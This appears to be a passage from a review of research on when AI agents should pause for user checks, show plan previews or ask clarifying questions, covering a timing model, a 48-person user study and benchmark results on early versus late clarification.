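The researchers used this pattern to build a model for deciding when to ask for a check. If the agent gets each step right with probability s, it gets k steps in a row right with probability s^k. At 90% accuracy per step, about 35% of ten-step tasks finish without an error. Frequent checks take time, but with fewer checks there are more steps to search and redo after an error.

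Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i, and the next check comes after step j. With the same accuracy and timings for every step, the expected remaining time is:

T(i, j) = c + s^(j−i) × V(j) + Σ s^(m−i−1) × (1 − s) × [(m − i) × g + x + (j − m + 1) × a + V(m − 1)]

The sum covers every step m, from i + 1 to j, where the first mistake could occur. The other symbols are:

- **c** is the time the user needs to check the work.
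- **g** is the time she needs to inspect one step while looking for the mistake.
- **x** is the time she needs to explain the correction.
- **a** is the time the agent needs to redo one step.
- **V(j)** is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, if the remaining checks are in the best places.

The second term covers the case where every step since the last check was right. The sum covers the cases where the user has to find a mistake, correct it and wait. A program works backwards from the final step to find the check positions that give the lowest total.

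For example, the agent in the study's shopping task took 20 seconds to redo each of its eight steps. If it makes a mistake at step 2, it has to redo seven steps (140 seconds) if the user checks only at the end, but only three (60 seconds) if she checks after step 4.

In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the model scheduled a check after nearly every step when the agent's accuracy was 70% or lower. At 99% accuracy, it scheduled only one, at the end. It also spaced checks further apart when they took longer or when mistakes were quicker to fix.

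#### The test with users

Zhou and colleagues then tested the timing model with 48 people from a university community, using a simulated agent to keep its speed and mistakes constant. Participants supervised the agent in online shopping, image editing and the cooking game *Overcooked*, once with checks scheduled by the timing model and once with a check only at the end.

| Task | Time saved by checking along the way |
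|---|---|
| Shopping | 47.6 seconds (17.4%) |
| Image editing | 17.4 seconds (7.5%) |
| *Overcooked* | 49.0 seconds (15.6%) |
| Average | 35.8 seconds (13.5%) |

With the extra checks, the average time fell from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred having them. The checks helped most when the mistake came early, cutting the total time by about 29%. They cut it by about 2% when the mistake came in the middle and made the task 4.5% longer when it came late.

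These figures probably overstate the average saving, because each pair of runs in the comparison contained a planted mistake. At the accuracy rates the researchers used in their timing model, about a third of runs would have had no mistake, and extra checks would only have slowed those down. The researchers also assumed in the model that users recognise a mistake whenever they check, but in the study of existing agents, participants failed to identify a mistake in 5 of 40 attempts.

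Users benefit from catching mistakes early, which is a reason to check the plan before the agent has done any work. Zhou and colleagues suggest this for mistakes that come from a poorly communicated goal. But their participants checked completed steps, and a plan can't reveal every early mistake. For example, in one of the trip-planning runs, the agent reported clicking on 4 July, while the screen showed 9 July.

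### How much should a preview show?

A longer preview takes more time to read but may expose more mismatches. With the illustrative values and L = 600, raising the chance of noticing a mismatch by 10 percentage points saves about 14 seconds per request. Extra detail that takes 15 seconds to read therefore has to raise that chance by slightly more than 10 points to be worthwhile.

Shape of AI advises designers to write plans that users can understand in a few seconds, let them expand individual steps, and let experienced users hide the plan. This advice is not backed by test results. None of the experiments described here varied only the length of a preview, so they can't show how long one should be.

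*Foresee* reports a pilot study with six people, who liked the idea of seeing the consequences of mistakes but rarely opened the optional previews. Once this information was shown directly on the screen, the last two participants said they consulted it before acting. The sample is tiny, but the result suggests that a crucial assumption, such as which year's policy the model will use, should be visible without a click.

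### Showing a plan or requiring approval

Waiting for approval can take much longer than reading the plan. If the officer goes to make coffee and returns five minutes later, the guide is delayed by five minutes, far more than the 34 seconds the preview saves on average.

If the model starts work while the user reads its plan, the preview causes little or no delay, but her correction may come too late to save much work. Action gating, described earlier, is a possible compromise because the model waits only before consequential steps.

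Shape of AI recommends asking for approval before tasks that need a lot of computing power, such as building a presentation or a draft app. It doesn't report a test of this advice. The *VeriPlan* study comes closest to testing it, but participants who couldn't confirm the rules also couldn't correct them, so the study doesn't separate the effect of requiring approval from the effect of allowing corrections.

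In the main *Foresee* study, the full version required people to choose between two methods at certain points before the instructions continued. On a seven-point scale, the 24 participants rated these choices an average of 4.8 for feeling in control and 3.1 for interruption. One participant described choosing arbitrarily. Because everyone had to make the choices, these ratings can't show whether optional ones would have worked better.

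A direct test would give all participants the same plan and editing tools but require only half of them to approve the plan. None of the experiments described here did this.

### Showing previews only when they are likely to help

With L = 600 and the other illustrative values, a preview saves time if the chance of a mismatch is above about 17%. If a system could estimate that chance for each request, it could skip previews that are unlikely to help.

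Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, propose a similar rule for clarifying questions, based on how ambiguous the request is, how serious a mistake would be and how much effort the question demands. The agent calculates:

net value = expected value after the answer − expected value now − cost of the question

The model asks the question with the highest net value, as long as that value is positive. Suppose it estimates a 70% chance that a user wants a guide for new staff and a 30% chance that she wants one for managers. The right guide is worth 10 points and the wrong one nothing. Guessing has an expected value of 7 points and asking has 10, so the question is worth asking if the time and attention it takes are worth less than 3 points. If the right guide were worth only 1 point, the limit would be 0.3.

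Dong and colleagues tested this rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons, but the exceptions matter for users' time. In one set of guessing tasks, the rule scored −0.96 when the penalty for asking was highest, while an agent that never asked scored 0. Dong and colleagues also assumed these penalties rather than measuring anyone's effort.

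*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) proposes a related approach for agents that use tools. The agent asks a question only when the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the user's goal and help it use the tools better. Both papers are about clarifying questions, so neither tests when to show a preview.

#### Early and late corrections

The right moment also depends on what information is missing. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, removed details from agents' instructions and supplied them at different points during the work. No users took part. The table gives results for two of their three benchmarks, as the average chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

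| Missing information | Given at the start | After 10% of the work | After 50% | After 90% | Never given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool-use tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Source of data, tool-use tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, coding tasks | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Source of data, coding tasks | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

On the tool-use tasks, supplying a missing goal was of little use unless it happened almost immediately. On the coding tasks, even late information helped, which contradicts the abstract's general claim that late clarification is worse than none. On the third benchmark, the agents failed so often that timing made little difference on the goal tasks.

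These results favour a preview before the work starts if the system may have misunderstood the goal. They also suggest that designers shouldn't leave the timing to the model. In a separate test, GPT-5.2 asked for help in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models may behave differently.

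#### Ambiguity, cost and risk

Slow or risky tasks are easier for software to detect than ambiguous requests. It can often estimate whether a task will take ten seconds or ten minutes, and it can check whether the agent has permission to send an email. It usually has to rely on the model's estimate of its uncertainty to detect ambiguity. Dong and colleagues found that such estimates were reasonably accurate for guessing animals but less accurate for diagnosing diseases.

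A model can also be confident and wrong. If it finds only last year's parental-leave policy, it may not detect any ambiguity in the officer's request, and a system that shows previews only for ambiguous requests would not show her one. A system that decides based on how much harm or wasted work a mistake could cause would still show her the plan before the agent emails the guide to all staff.
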